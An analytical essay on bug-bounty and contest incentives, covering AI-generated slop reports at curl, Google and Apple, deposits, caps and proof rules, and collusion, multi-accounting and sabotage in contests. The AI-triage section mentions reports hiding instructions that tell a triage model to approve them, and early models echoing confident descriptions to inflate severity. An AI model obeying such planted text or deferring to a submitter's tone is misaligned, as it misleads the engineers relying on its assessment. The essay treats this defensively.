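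A safe harbor protects researchers least when they and the company disagree about whether they followed the rules. In 2026, a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows flaws. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft said it had received no details beforehand. According to Notebookcheck, the researcher replied that Microsoft had deleted the account they used to report flaws and had paid them nothing. Microsoft condemned the publication and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit, which many people took as a threat. After days of public criticism, it said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people who publish security research (Page, 2026, *Microsoft reaches for olive branch after public dustup with 0-day researcher*). That statement may reassure other researchers.

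### What better pay and clearer rules achieve

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum bug bounty for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The program received reports of about three more flaws a month in those systems, while similar Google programs with unchanged rewards had no significant increase. The total number of flaws reported rose by 37%, but the researchers could not establish that the higher rewards caused this.

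They also calculated how strongly researchers responded to pay, dividing the percentage increase in flaws by the percentage increase in the average reward. For reports of exceptional quality, the result was 1.34, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 5.39. For all flaws rated high or critical, it was 0.24. Before the reward increase, Google paid about $23,000 a month for roughly 10 of these flaws, and afterward it paid about $116,000 a month for roughly 15. Each additional flaw cost about $17,000, which could still be a bargain if it prevented a serious breach.

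After Google raised its rewards, the number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed. Existing participants found more of the valuable flaws, and a few very productive newcomers arrived, possibly from other companies' programs. A sponsor that copied Google might gain less if its rivals also raised their rewards. Google's classification decisions also mattered more after the increase, because rewards for the least important systems stayed the same.

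Rules appear to matter to bug hunters about as much as pay. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate factors in choosing a program, and scope came first. Its lead over rewards was small. Under their model, a typical hunter would rate scope higher about 57% of the time. The hunters complained most about slow responses and disappointing decisions. The survey probably understates these problems, because people who had already given up on bug bounties were unlikely to take part.

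Sponsors also have to keep attracting new people. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one program. The chance of finding a flaw also falls with a program's age, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, so the chance in a program ten times as old is about 40% as high. Newcomers can often see how a sponsor has treated others, and ten of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said they used published reports to judge a program before joining.

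## Worthless submissions and the cost of checking them

Most reports to Google's bounty programs don't lead to a bug in any product, according to Wang and colleagues, but someone still has to read each one to find that out.

### When a weak report is worth sending

A researcher who cares only about money will send a report when

$$pW > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the sponsor pays, *W* is the reward and *c* is the cost of writing the report. A 5% chance at $500 is worth $25. A researcher who needs $100 worth of time to write the report won't bother, but one who can have an AI write it for $1 gains $24 on average. The cost of checking does not appear in the inequality, because the sponsor bears it.

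A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to check a typical report, according to *Agents vs. agents*, by the search software company Elastic. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, says checking takes two or three hours at the software company Splunk, and five or six for a complex case. If one report in 20 is real, even Elastic's lower figures mean 10 to 20 hours of checking for each real flaw.

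When reports become cheaper to write, researchers submit more of them, even if the prize and the rules stay the same. Suppose researchers have noticed 1,000 oddities in a company's software. Fifty of them have an even chance of being real flaws, and the other 950 have a 1% chance. If a report costs $100 to write, only the 50 are worth writing up, and the company spends about 38 hours checking them, at 45 minutes each, to find 25 flaws. If a report costs $1, all 1,000 are worth sending, and the company spends 750 hours to find about 35 flaws. The checking time per flaw found rises from 1.5 hours to nearly 22.

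A deposit that the researcher loses on rejection puts some of this cost back on the sender. The deposit *D* that exactly removes the gain is

$$D = \frac{pW - c}{1-p}$$

For the 5% report this is $25.26, so a $25 deposit leaves the sender an average gain of 25 cents.

| Chance of a $500 reward | Average gain, writing costs $100 | Average gain, writing costs $1 | The same with a $25 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
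| 50% | $150 | $249 | $236.50 |
| 20% | $0 | $99 | $79 |
| 5% | –$75 | $24 | $0.25 |
| 1% | –$95 | $4 | –$20.75 |

The deposit hardly affects someone with a good report, but the right amount depends on the prize. A report with a 1% chance of winning $50,000 has an expected payout of $500. To make submitting it unprofitable, a sponsor would need a deposit of about $504, which few honest researchers would risk on a stranger's judgment.

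### From slop to overload at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices, including phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on its security reports for years. The project opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. By the time the bounty closed, researchers had reported 87 confirmed flaws and earned over $100,000, much of it from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that companies pay into.

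Bad reports were common from the start but quick to dismiss. Of the first 415, 64 were real security flaws and 77 were ordinary bugs or similar. Stenberg compared the rest to the stupidest spam emails. AI made bad reports harder to recognize. In December 2023, someone with a decent HackerOne reputation sent a tidy report of a memory flaw and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then questioned the sender for hours before concluding that the flaw did not exist.

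The share of reports to curl that identified real flaws fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed AI, but also people who inflated minor findings and argued at length instead of helping with a fix. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that payment would stop on January 31. The project also moved its reports to GitHub, but GitHub emailed the full text of every report, which could leak, and curl could not publish invalid reports or label them as AI slop. In February, *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a return to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards.

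Ending payment seemed to work at first. Fewer reports were arriving by February 12, though some were still AI slop, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* warned that the change of platform might explain the drop. From about March, the reports became better and more numerous. By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*. Most were long and detailed. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, gives a confirmation rate of 15% to 16% and adds that nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

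At these rates, a period that brought 100 reports and at most five real flaws in 2025 would bring 200 reports and about 30 real flaws in 2026. The other 170 would not all be worthless, because about 86 of the 200 reports would describe bugs that are worth fixing but have little to do with security. This estimate uses the average share of reports that describe "just a bug" in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), which is about 43%.

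True reports take more work than false ones. Stenberg's team has to verify each real flaw, judge its importance, write a fix, work out when the error entered the code, write a public advisory and keep the researcher informed. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, reported that the team had 12 confirmed flaws waiting for the next release in late May and 18 by June 12. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week, was working more than ever and worried about the team's health. A filter against worthless reports would not have helped much, because these reports were good. Stenberg asked for money to hire more developers.

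All the flaws confirmed in curl in the last few years were of low or medium severity, so the project simplified how it handles them. According to Stenberg, it has asked researchers since October 26, 2026 to report such flaws openly on GitHub, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. This probably saves work, but it shows attackers minor flaws before a fix is out.

It is hard to know how much of the slop the bounties caused. Stenberg suspected they caused a lot of it. But according to HackerOne's figures, reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Money alone can't explain that difference. Part of the reason may be curl's fame, since finding a flaw in it looks good on a researcher's record.

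### Google's pause

Google still had the older kind of problem in autumn 2026. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program, started in 2022, covers free software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. On October 1, the program stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. Google attributed the change to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software), and some product flaws may qualify under its separate cloud program. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

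Google had tried a milder remedy first. In March it complained that some reports contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and that others described real coding errors that no attacker could reach. It then demanded stronger proof for some reports and dropped some of the smaller rewards, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. Seven months later it closed the category anyway.

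Google's experience seems to contradict curl's, where quality had recovered by spring, possibly because Google still paid and curl did not, so people hoping for easy money had moved on to Google. However, Stenberg's informal poll found better reports at many other projects too, including Firefox, which pays. Google was also describing only the automated submissions it received. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, written for HackerOne, Lee reports that submissions across the industry more than doubled after new AI models came out in February 2026, and that the increase included both excellent findings and unverifiable ones. Open-source programs were the worst affected, partly because many researchers ran similar tools on the same public code and submitted the same flaws.

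### Why researchers don't check their own reports

Someone who has found a suspected flaw can often test it more cheaply than the sponsor can, having just worked through the code. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, explained why many don't. In their model, a researcher spends *t* hours looking for flaws and *v* hours checking them. If *N*(*t*) is the number of suspected flaws, *p* the share that are real, *W* the reward and *w* the value of an hour, the researcher's gain is

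$$pW \cdot N(t) - w(t+v)$$

In this model, checking only lowers the sender's payoff, because it can't make a false flaw real and there is no penalty for a false report. The sender's best choice is therefore to set *v* to zero and send everything.

Laszka and colleagues compared three remedies. A sponsor can accept reports only from researchers with a good enough record, limit how many reports each researcher sends, or deduct money for every invalid report. They called the last one a validation reward because it gives researchers a financial reason to check their findings. If the deduction is $25 and one finding in five is real, checking a finding before reporting it saves $20 on average, so a researcher will check whenever it takes less than $20 worth of time.

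They then calculated the sponsor's benefit in a numerical example where a valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing one. When all researchers were good at checking, the record requirement raised the benefit by 70%, the deduction by 69% and the limit by 55%. When they added a group that was worse at checking, the increases were 31%, 52% and 13%. The deduction did best in the mixed group because each researcher could check as much as was worthwhile, instead of having to match everyone else's accuracy. The limit was also easy to set wrongly, and a strict one could leave the sponsor worse off than no policy.

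These percentages depend on the formulas chosen for the model, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. In the model, any of the three remedies can also drive researchers away if the reward is too small, since checking uses up what little they would have earned.

### Reputation thresholds

HackerOne lets sponsors refuse reports from people whose share of valid reports is too low. Before it began to tackle the problem in 2015, sponsors marked 54% of all submissions invalid. According to HackerOne, which Laszka and colleagues cite, the validity requirement and a limit on the number of reports together cut that share to about 25%. These figures don't show which measure did more, or how many real flaws went unreported because the finder wasn't allowed to submit them.

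Newcomers most obviously lose out, since they have no record. Those who get a few chances may still fail by bad luck. Suppose a program requires at least half of a person's reports to be valid and applies the rule after three reports. A promising beginner who is right 60% of the time, which is very good by curl's standards, has a 35% chance of falling short, compared with 99% for a spammer who is right 5% of the time. Honest disagreements over scope or duplicates can also spoil a good researcher's record. A sponsor that keeps out newcomers will eventually run short of discoveries.

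A sponsor can use reputation to decide whose reports to review first instead of whom to exclude. HackerOne's routing system considers a researcher's record when assigning reports to analysts, and helps them distinguish trusted people from new accounts that only run automated tools. Newcomers may have to wait longer, but that is much better than being refused, especially if the time of submission still determines who was first. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026, as Hale reported, which also lets beginners take part.

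Reputation is a weaker signal than it used to be, because a person with a good record can start using AI carelessly. The person who reported a nonexistent memory flaw in curl had a decent record.

### Limits on the number of reports

In June 2026, Apple capped the number of reports a researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day cool-off period. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* quotes the company as saying researchers "can easily request an increase to that limit at any time." A cap gives people a reason to check their findings and send the best ones first.

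Apple's limit on bug bounty submissions falls hardest on whoever finds the most bugs. Bynario, a seven-person security company, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). One let an attacker get unrestricted access to a Mac, but Bynario could not report it because it had reached the limit. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026. After the Financial Times asked about the case, Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings.

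Apple had not yet confirmed the 50 bugs, so some may be false, but it had already fixed one of Bynario's earlier findings in a software update. The cap would have done less harm if Apple had raised it automatically for people whose earlier reports had proved valid. Because the cap counts open reports, Apple's own delays can also stop researchers from submitting. Someone whose five reports sit unread for three months can't send another in that time, however good it is.

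### Deposits and fees

Stuart Schechter suggested in 2002 that people who report flaws should pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues noted in 2016 that nobody did this, because it would put off too many researchers. Crypto platforms now do something similar. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of $25 in USDC, a digital currency, for each report. Code4rena keeps the deposit if the report is invalid and returns it if the report is valid, or if the flaw is real but the sponsor chooses not to fix it. Most bounty programs on Sherlock also require a deposit.

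A $25 deposit is well below the cost of checking a false report. If an engineer's hour costs $100, Elastic's estimate puts that cost at $50 to $100 a report. A deposit of $50 to $100 would make researchers check their own reports whenever they could do it for less than the sponsor, but it would also make honest mistakes expensive. Even a $25 deposit is harder on beginners. A researcher who is right 80% of the time loses an average of $5 per report, while one who is right 30% of the time loses $17.50.

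Deposits also make the choice of judge more important. On Code4rena the sponsor usually judges submissions, so a researcher who reports a real flaw can lose both the reward and the deposit if the sponsor decides wrongly. Code4rena appoints new judges for an appeal only with the sponsor's permission.

Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* describes a gentler version. The sponsor sets the deposit, $100 in Cantina's example, and researchers get it back after an ordinary rejection. They lose it for spam, obviously AI-generated reports, repeated abuse or deliberately exaggerated severity. For the 5% report from the table, a $100 deposit removes the gain if Cantina recognizes about a quarter of the rejected reports as spam. Spam is hard to recognize, however, and researchers with real findings could lose their deposits because their reports look AI-generated. Stenberg has pointed out that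 some people use AI to write up real findings in a language they don't know well.

The Ethereum network's bounty is harsher. Researchers must destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before sending a report, and they get no refund even if the report is valid. This kind of fee deters spam as effectively as a deposit, but it charges honest researchers as much as spammers. One advantage is that the sponsor cannot profit from rejecting a report.

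Stenberg considered a submission fee for curl and decided against it. Charging people in many countries is complicated, refunds and complaints create more work, and some people with real findings would not pay. The first two problems are smaller on crypto platforms, where contestants usually already have a digital wallet. The third remains, especially for students and people in poorer countries, for whom $25 may be several days' spending money.

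### Requiring a working proof

Sponsors can also refuse to pay for a flaw until they have seen it demonstrated. Since March 2026, Firefox's bounty has required a simple test case that its engineers can run, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), and reports without credible evidence get a much lower priority. Immunefi's *Audit Comp*, the rules of a contest on the blockchain software Firedancer, excludes reports that show a piece of code can run but not that an attacker could exploit it.

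A proof takes the researcher more work to produce, but it lets the sponsor check a report by running a program instead of following an argument. Producing one also catches honest errors before anyone else sees them. XBOW's AI tool reached first place on HackerOne's US ranking with 285 reported flaws. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* reports that Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credited fixed tests that checked each finding without relying on a language model. So an AI can send reports in bulk without overwhelming the recipients with worthless ones, if its owner has a reason to test them.

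But a working demonstration doesn't always show a security flaw. When Elastic tries to reproduce the attacks that look most promising, only about half prove to be real flaws. The rest either fail, often because the researcher used an old version, or turn out to be normal behavior under the researcher's own settings.

This filter wrongly excludes people who can spot a flaw but not build an attack. Some flaws appear only under rare timing or on expensive equipment, and others are dangerous to demonstrate on a live system. A beginner who notices one may have no safe way to prove it. Mozilla's solution is reasonable, since it still accepts unproved reports but puts them at the back of the queue and doesn't pay for them. Apple rewards good proof with faster payment. In some of its top categories, researchers who use its Target Flags to show that an attack works get paid as soon as Apple verifies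 the report, without waiting for a fix.

### Sorting reports with AI

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Reading them all by hand would take 700 to 1,400 hours. Its AI system analyzes a typical report for about $2, or under $3,000 for all of them. One AI agent assesses the report in eight stages, and a second reviews the case independently. If the flaw seems plausible, the system tries the attack on a disposable machine. An engineer makes the final decision.

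Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found that it agreed with its engineers 85% of the time. That rate is a poor guide to how many real flaws the system would reject. At curl in 2025, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with Stenberg's team at least 95% of the time while missing every real flaw. Elastic also reports that, in a smaller sample of 300, the AI judged 84% of reports correctly, and engineers had accepted 68% of the reports it marked for acceptance. If 30% of the sample were real flaws, the AI missed about 12% of them. If only 20% were real, it missed about 62%.

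The engineer's review should catch some of these mistakes, but a tired engineer may just accept the AI's verdict. Nitu tries to prevent this at Splunk by requiring the AI to give positive evidence before it rejects a report. To call a report a duplicate, for example, the AI has to show that both reports have the same cause and affect the same operation. If the evidence is incomplete, it gives no verdict. Crypto platforms also keep people in charge. Sherlock offers its sponsors AI that can spot duplicates and draft replies, but its senior auditors propose the verdicts and the sponsor decides.

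AI triage is most likely to fail people with unusual findings. Elastic's system requires more evidence in categories where engineers have rarely accepted reports. This is sensible on average, but whoever reports the first real flaw in such a category must meet a higher standard because of other people's bad reports.

Using AI to check reports also gives dishonest contestants a new target. In over 30% of cases, early versions of Elastic's system repeated the researcher's description without checking it, so a confident tone could raise the severity rating. A report can also contain hidden instructions for the AI to approve it. Elastic's main defense is that its AI cannot pay anyone, close a report or write to a researcher. That limits the damage, but the engineer still has to notice when the analysis is wrong.

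### Ending payment

With no reward, *W* is zero, so even a report that costs $1 to produce loses money. Removing the reward is therefore the simplest filter, but it has limits. After curl did this, reports soon returned in greater numbers than before, because people also report flaws for reputation, for practice or to help, and AI had made reporting easier for them too.

Curl did not visibly lose any discoveries when it stopped paying for reports, since it confirmed far more flaws in 2026 than before. But AI tools improved at the same time, and curl might have received still more with a bounty. Few sponsors can rely on fame to attract reports, as curl can. Independent researchers who live on rewards lose the most when payments end, and they will move to programs that pay. Google got more of its most valuable reports when it raised rewards, so losing these researchers could seriously hurt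 a company whose flaws are hard to find.

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that sponsors have other ways to reduce AI-generated reports, but that open-source projects may find them harder to use because of their open principles and limited resources. A company can hire more reviewers or invite only researchers it knows, while a volunteer project that wants to accept reports from anyone has to read them all.

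## Collusion, multiple accounts and sabotage among contestants

Contestants can scare rivals away, mark down rivals' work, trade answers with friends or enter the same contest under several names. A sponsor that checks submissions one at a time can miss these tactics. Some of them are legal, and some even help the sponsor.

### Registering early on Topcoder

Topcoder shows each contestant's name and a rating based on past results as soon as they register for a contest. Archak (2010), in *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk*, found that strong contestants seem to register early to keep rivals away. The study covers 1,966 software design contests and 1,722 development contests from 2003 to 2009. In two-person design contests, the highest-rated contestant registered first in 92 of 153 cases, or 60%, compared with the 50% expected if people registered in random order. The figure was 52% in three-person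 design contests, where chance would give 33%, and 47% in four-person ones, where it would give 25%.

Strong contestants might register early just because they are keen, so Archak also looked at who signed up next. Within a project, for each extra point in the highest rating among those already registered, the next person's rating was about half a point lower. Part of this could be a statistical artifact, because if one member of a small group is above the group's average, the others must average below it, whatever their motives.

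If the estimate is right, a contestant with 700 more rating points faces a top rival who is 350 points weaker, which raises the chance of first prize by about 19 percentage points. In a contest that pays $1,000 for first place and $500 for second, that advantage is worth about $94.50. Contestants can register without submitting an entry. Those who often fail to deliver can lose a bonus, but only about 20% had a record good enough to earn one, and Archak found similar results after excluding them. A strong contestant could therefore register for several contests, scare rivals away from all of them and submit an entry only to the best one.

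Archak left open whether early registration hurts the sponsor, but thought the benefit was probably larger than the loss. Contestants did better work against strong opponents, scoring 6 to 8 points higher out of 100 for every 1,000 points of the top rival's rating, so a rival rated 350 points lower would reduce quality by two or three points. But half of the design contests drew no more than two submissions, and early registration helps strong contestants spread out instead of crowding into one contest and leaving another empty.

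How much a sponsor loses when people are deterred from entering a contest may depend on how many would otherwise have entered. In *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 645 Topcoder problems and found that adding competitors lowered individual scores but raised the best score. A sponsor who needs only one good program cares about the best score, so it loses something whenever a capable person stays away.

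### Rating rivals on Threadless

Threadless, an American T-shirt company, lets designers rate each other's entries in its weekly contests from zero to five stars. In *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024) studied 38 million ratings that about 75,000 designers gave to more than 150,000 designs between 2001 and 2011. Threadless never revealed individual ratings, so a designer could give a good rival zero stars without anyone finding out.

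A zero can also be an honest opinion. Designers often rated entries in weeks when they had none of their own, so the researchers could compare each designer's ratings in those weeks with the ones they gave while competing. This accounts for people who are always harsh. To account for designs that deserve a zero, the researchers also compared the ratings that competitors and non-competitors gave the same design. Any extra zeros from competitors are then probably sabotage.

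On average there were none. Competitors were slightly less likely to give a zero, by 0.8 percentage points. But the average hides large differences in skill, which the researchers measured by the scores of a designer's earlier entries. In their model, competing changes the chance of a zero, in percentage points, by

$$-7.1 + 1.2s + 1.9t$$

where *s* is the skill of the person giving the rating and *t* the skill of the person receiving it. Two average designers have skills of about 2.3, and the change is close to zero. If both have a skill of 4, the chance rises by 5.3 points. If the same strong designer rates someone with a skill of 1, it falls by 0.4 points. The best designers therefore save their sabotage for the people most likely to beat them.

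Weaker designers mostly promote themselves. About three quarters of contestants rated their own design, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's work was 1.8. Self-promotion declines with skill, but not by much. Designers with a skill of 1 are about 90 percentage points more likely to give five stars to their own design than to someone else's, compared with 74 points for those with a skill of 4. Most strong designers seem to sabotage others as well as promote themselves.

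Two changes at Threadless in 2005 support the view that designers did this to win. When the company doubled the prize from $500 to $1,000, competitors became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a zero, relative to non-competitors. After Threadless began removing designs that averaged below 1.5 stars after 100 ratings, designers voted for themselves earlier, typically when 25% of a design's ratings had come in instead of 43%. This second result is weaker evidence, because someone who sincerely loved their own design would also hurry to save it.

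According to Riedl and colleagues, sabotage changed which design came first in 12% of contests, and self-promotion in only 1.4%. Each design received about 250 ratings, and a single five-star vote for one's own design makes little difference when most rivals cast one too. An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019), found more sabotage in larger contests than in smaller ones. The sabotage results are more surprising, because in a contest with 400 entries, lowering one rival's ratings helps every other contestant as much as the saboteur, so there should be little reason to do it.

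Sabotage also affected which designers entered again. After unusually heavy sabotage, the least skilled fifth of designers were about 16% less likely to enter the next contest, while the most skilled fifth were 12% more likely to enter. Threadless could have avoided much of the problem by ignoring competitors' ratings, which made up only about a fifth of the total.

### Breaking rivals' programs on Codeforces

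The rules of Codeforces, a programming contest site, allow contestants to "hack" a rival's program by finding an error in it (Becker, 2022, *May the Codeforces Be With You*). If the hack works, the attacker gains points and Codeforces removes the program from the contest. In the site's standard format, the attacker supplies an input and Codeforces runs the program on it. A successful hack earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50, so an attack is worth trying only if it has more than a one in three chance of working.

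Unlike a zero-star rating, a hack cannot harm a program that works. The platform also gets thousands of motivated people to look for errors its own tests missed, and rewards them only with points.

However, attackers do not always choose the worst programs. Becker describes a study of a change Codeforces made to the colors that mark contestants' ranks, which made some people appear to drop a level through no fault of their own. Rivals then hacked them more often, but most of the new attacks were less successful than usual, and they left less time for finding programs with real errors. One of the researchers, Yash Babar, suggested hiding contestants' identities, but that would not stop someone with two accounts from submitting a deliberately broken program under one name and hacking it under the other.

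### Extra accounts and shared code

In a Sybil attack, one contestant opens several accounts to pose as many. This gets around submission limits and can win the contestant more than one prize. In May 2026, a contestant in a $10,000 Zindi contest on predicting sunlight at weather stations noticed eight accounts with similar, excellent scores. According to the contestant's post, *How to catch a cheater?* (2026), all eight had opened that day and used all 10 of their daily submissions.

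The contest's scoring made extra submissions unusually valuable. Part of the score measured whether predictions for each station were too high or too low on average. *Detecting multi-accounting, TAHMO edition* (2026), a post by another contestant or possibly the same one, explains how to extract this information from the leaderboard. The attacker submits zeros for every station, then changes one station's predictions to 1,500 and compares the two scores. Getting the error close to zero takes at least 41 submissions, which would take one account five days but could take eight accounts a single day.

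The post also proposes two ways to catch people who do this. An account that gets the hardest stations right without making any test submissions probably got the numbers from another account. Organizers can also compare everyone's files. The writer's own models, built with different methods, had a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, so a similarity above 0.99 between two accounts would be suspicious.

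But this contest had 760 active contestants, who form 288,420 pairs. If only one innocent pair in 10,000 passed the threshold by chance, the test would flag about 29 innocent pairs. Contestants who started from the same public code would match more often. Similarity is therefore useful for choosing which accounts to review, but it is a poor reason to ban anyone.

Zindi removed the reported accounts and several others from the leaderboard and put their owners on probation. One user on the original list objected that their account was older and that they had not submitted anything for five days, and the person who posted the list apologized. Another user complained that Zindi had caught only the secondary accounts and that whoever ran them could still be competing under a main account. Zindi has also let flagged users appeal by submitting code that reproduces their entries. This helps honest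 contestants, but someone who runs several accounts may have working code for all of them.

For a first offense, Zindi deducts 2,000 points and bars the contestant from prizes for six months. This penalty doesn't deter someone using a one-day-old account unless Zindi can link it to their real one. Contestants suggested identity checks like Kaggle's, but one warned that these are expensive and put people off. Another suggested closing registration a week or two before the deadline. That would cost little, but cheaters could open their extra accounts earlier.

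In a contest with several prizes, someone with extra accounts can also take prize places from other contestants. turneja (2026) alleged in *Severe case of cheating and alt-accounting on ICPC 2025 Online Challenge* that this had happened in a 16-day programming contest with a top prize of €8,000. Several accounts with little or no history had displaced the leaders in the last six hours. The timing is suspicious, but honest contestants also have reason to hide a good solution until the end.

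Two teams can gain a similar advantage by secretly sharing code. They get much of the benefit of merging but keep two sets of submissions and two chances at a prize. Kaggle forbids this but lets contestants publish code for everyone. Private sharing is hard to detect, so organizers sometimes set a trap. In capture-the-flag contests, teams solve security puzzles to find secret strings called flags, which they submit for points. The organizers of one contest, TAMUctf, used a fake account to send a flag to a member of InfoSecIITR, an Indian team. Another member submitted it, despite what the team described as strict warnings, and the team expelled both. A planted flag is much better evidence than two similar files, because a team has no innocent way to get it.

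### The contest that banned 65 teams

In 2026, the organizers of BYUCTF, a capture-the-flag contest at Brigham Young University, had to ban 65 teams before they could publish a top ten. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026), by one of the organizers, reports that the first 21 teams were all banned. The organizers had banned very few teams the year before, though the writer admits they may not have been looking.

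The 65 bans cover several offenses, and the organizers gave no count for each. Some teams had used AI to solve the puzzles, which the rules prohibited. Others had shared flags or entered twice. Apart from AI use, the most common offense by far was using a second team to get around submission limits in puzzles that required finding information in public sources. The answer to such a puzzle might be the name of a restaurant in a photograph. If there are 20 plausible restaurants and each team gets five guesses, a second team can rule out five wrong ones without using any of the first team's guesses.

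The RITSEC contest disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams in 2026 for breaking its rule against AI. According to *ritsec 2026* (sylvie.fyi, 2026), written by the organizer in charge of the puzzles, most of them had submitted false flags that looked reasonable but that no person solving the puzzle would have reached. Checking for such flags catches a team whose AI guesses, but it would not catch two teams that share a correct flag. About 20 teams appealed and one succeeded, but this is weak evidence of how many bans were wrong because most disqualified teams did not appeal. Some contestants complained on the website CTFtime that the rules were vague.

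AI use also makes collusion harder to detect, because two teams that give the same model the same puzzle may submit similar programs without communicating.

### Sabotage in the Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could piece together five shredded documents. A team at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) put the pieces on an online board where anyone could move them. The board attracted more than 3,500 people, and the team had solved the first three puzzles in four days and reached second place when someone began to pull the fourth puzzle apart.

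The attacker was a programmer from a rival team, whom *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* calls Adam. The article reports that he and a friend scattered finished sections and piled pieces on top of each other, which was easy because the board let users select many pieces at once. In the first attack, one user took 416 moves and less than an hour to undo what 342 people had built with 39,299 moves over 38 hours. Adam said he had checked DARPA's rules and found nothing that forbade it.

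UCSD restored the board from saved copies, but participation suffered. Nicolas Stefanovitch, a data scientist who later studied the records, found that 98% of the puzzle's earlier users came back at least once, but they took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks, and nobody new joined. Some of them might have tired of a large, difficult puzzle anyway. The team never finished the puzzle and came sixth.

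Stefanovitch could measure how well the crowd recovered on its own in only one small attack, because the team had reversed the larger ones. In just over two minutes, the attacker used 190 moves to break 88 correct links between pieces. Sixteen users repaired all but two of the links in a little over three minutes, but they needed 628 moves, more than three times as many as the attacker.

Stefanovitch concluded that two people using eight logins had done nearly all the damage, although during the attacks the team thought it was facing a large group. Most of the users who looked like attackers were honest people moving pieces quickly to repair the board, so banning everyone who looked suspicious would have removed some of the most useful helpers. Stefanovitch could identify Adam only because Adam had first logged in with an email address from his own website.

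The team tried to make attacks harder by requiring registration, preventing pieces from stacking and limiting users to one move every 30 seconds. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013) argue in *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* that raising the cost of an attack can backfire. In their model, two teams compete for a prize, and an attack costs a fraction *q* of its value. The weaker team can take the lead by attacking, but only if the leader does not attack too.

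If the leader attacks, it keeps its lead and gets 1 − *q*. If it holds back, it wins only when the weaker team also holds back. The leader is indifferent between the two when the weaker team attacks with probability *q*. By similar reasoning, the weaker team is indifferent when the leader attacks with probability 1 − *q*. The weaker team wins when it attacks and the leader does not, which has probability

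$$q \times \bigl(1-(1-q)\bigr) = q^2$$

If an attack costs half the prize, the weaker team wins 25% of the time. If it costs 90% of the prize, the weaker team wins 81% of the time, because the leader rarely pays for an attack just to protect its position.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the leader can protect itself only by attacking, but UCSD could not have saved its puzzle by vandalizing Adam's computer. The model also assumes that an attacker always loses less by attacking than the prize is worth. If the penalty for being caught outweighs the prize, nobody attacks, so a serious ban can still work if organizers can identify the attacker. The advice to limit the damage from each attack is more convincing. The weaker team is within reach of the leader 75% of the time if an attack can take away half of the best possible lead, but only 19% of the time if it can take away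 a tenth. UCSD could have limited the damage by locking finished sections of the puzzle.

### How the prize affects the motive

A single large prize gives contestants a reason to hurt rivals and keep their methods secret. Drawing on four years of contests run by US government agencies, *Cheaters, Thieves, Saboteurs & Other Nefarious Competitors* (Marcoullier, 2014) suggests recognizing several people or teams for different contributions.

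A single prize can encourage the leaders to collude. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of winning $10,000. If they secretly agree to split the money, each still expects $4,000, but each one's chance of getting paid doubles to 80%. If they also share code and raise their joint chance to 90%, each expects $4,500, while everyone else's combined chance falls from 20% to 10%. The sponsor may get a better entry from the shared code, but it gets a worse one if the two agree to stop working because they are already far ahead.

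Offering several prizes makes extra accounts more profitable. If a contest pays $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000 for the top three places, one person with the best model can enter slightly different versions under three names and take all $10,000. With one prize, the extra names would only allow more submissions and slightly improve the chance of winning.

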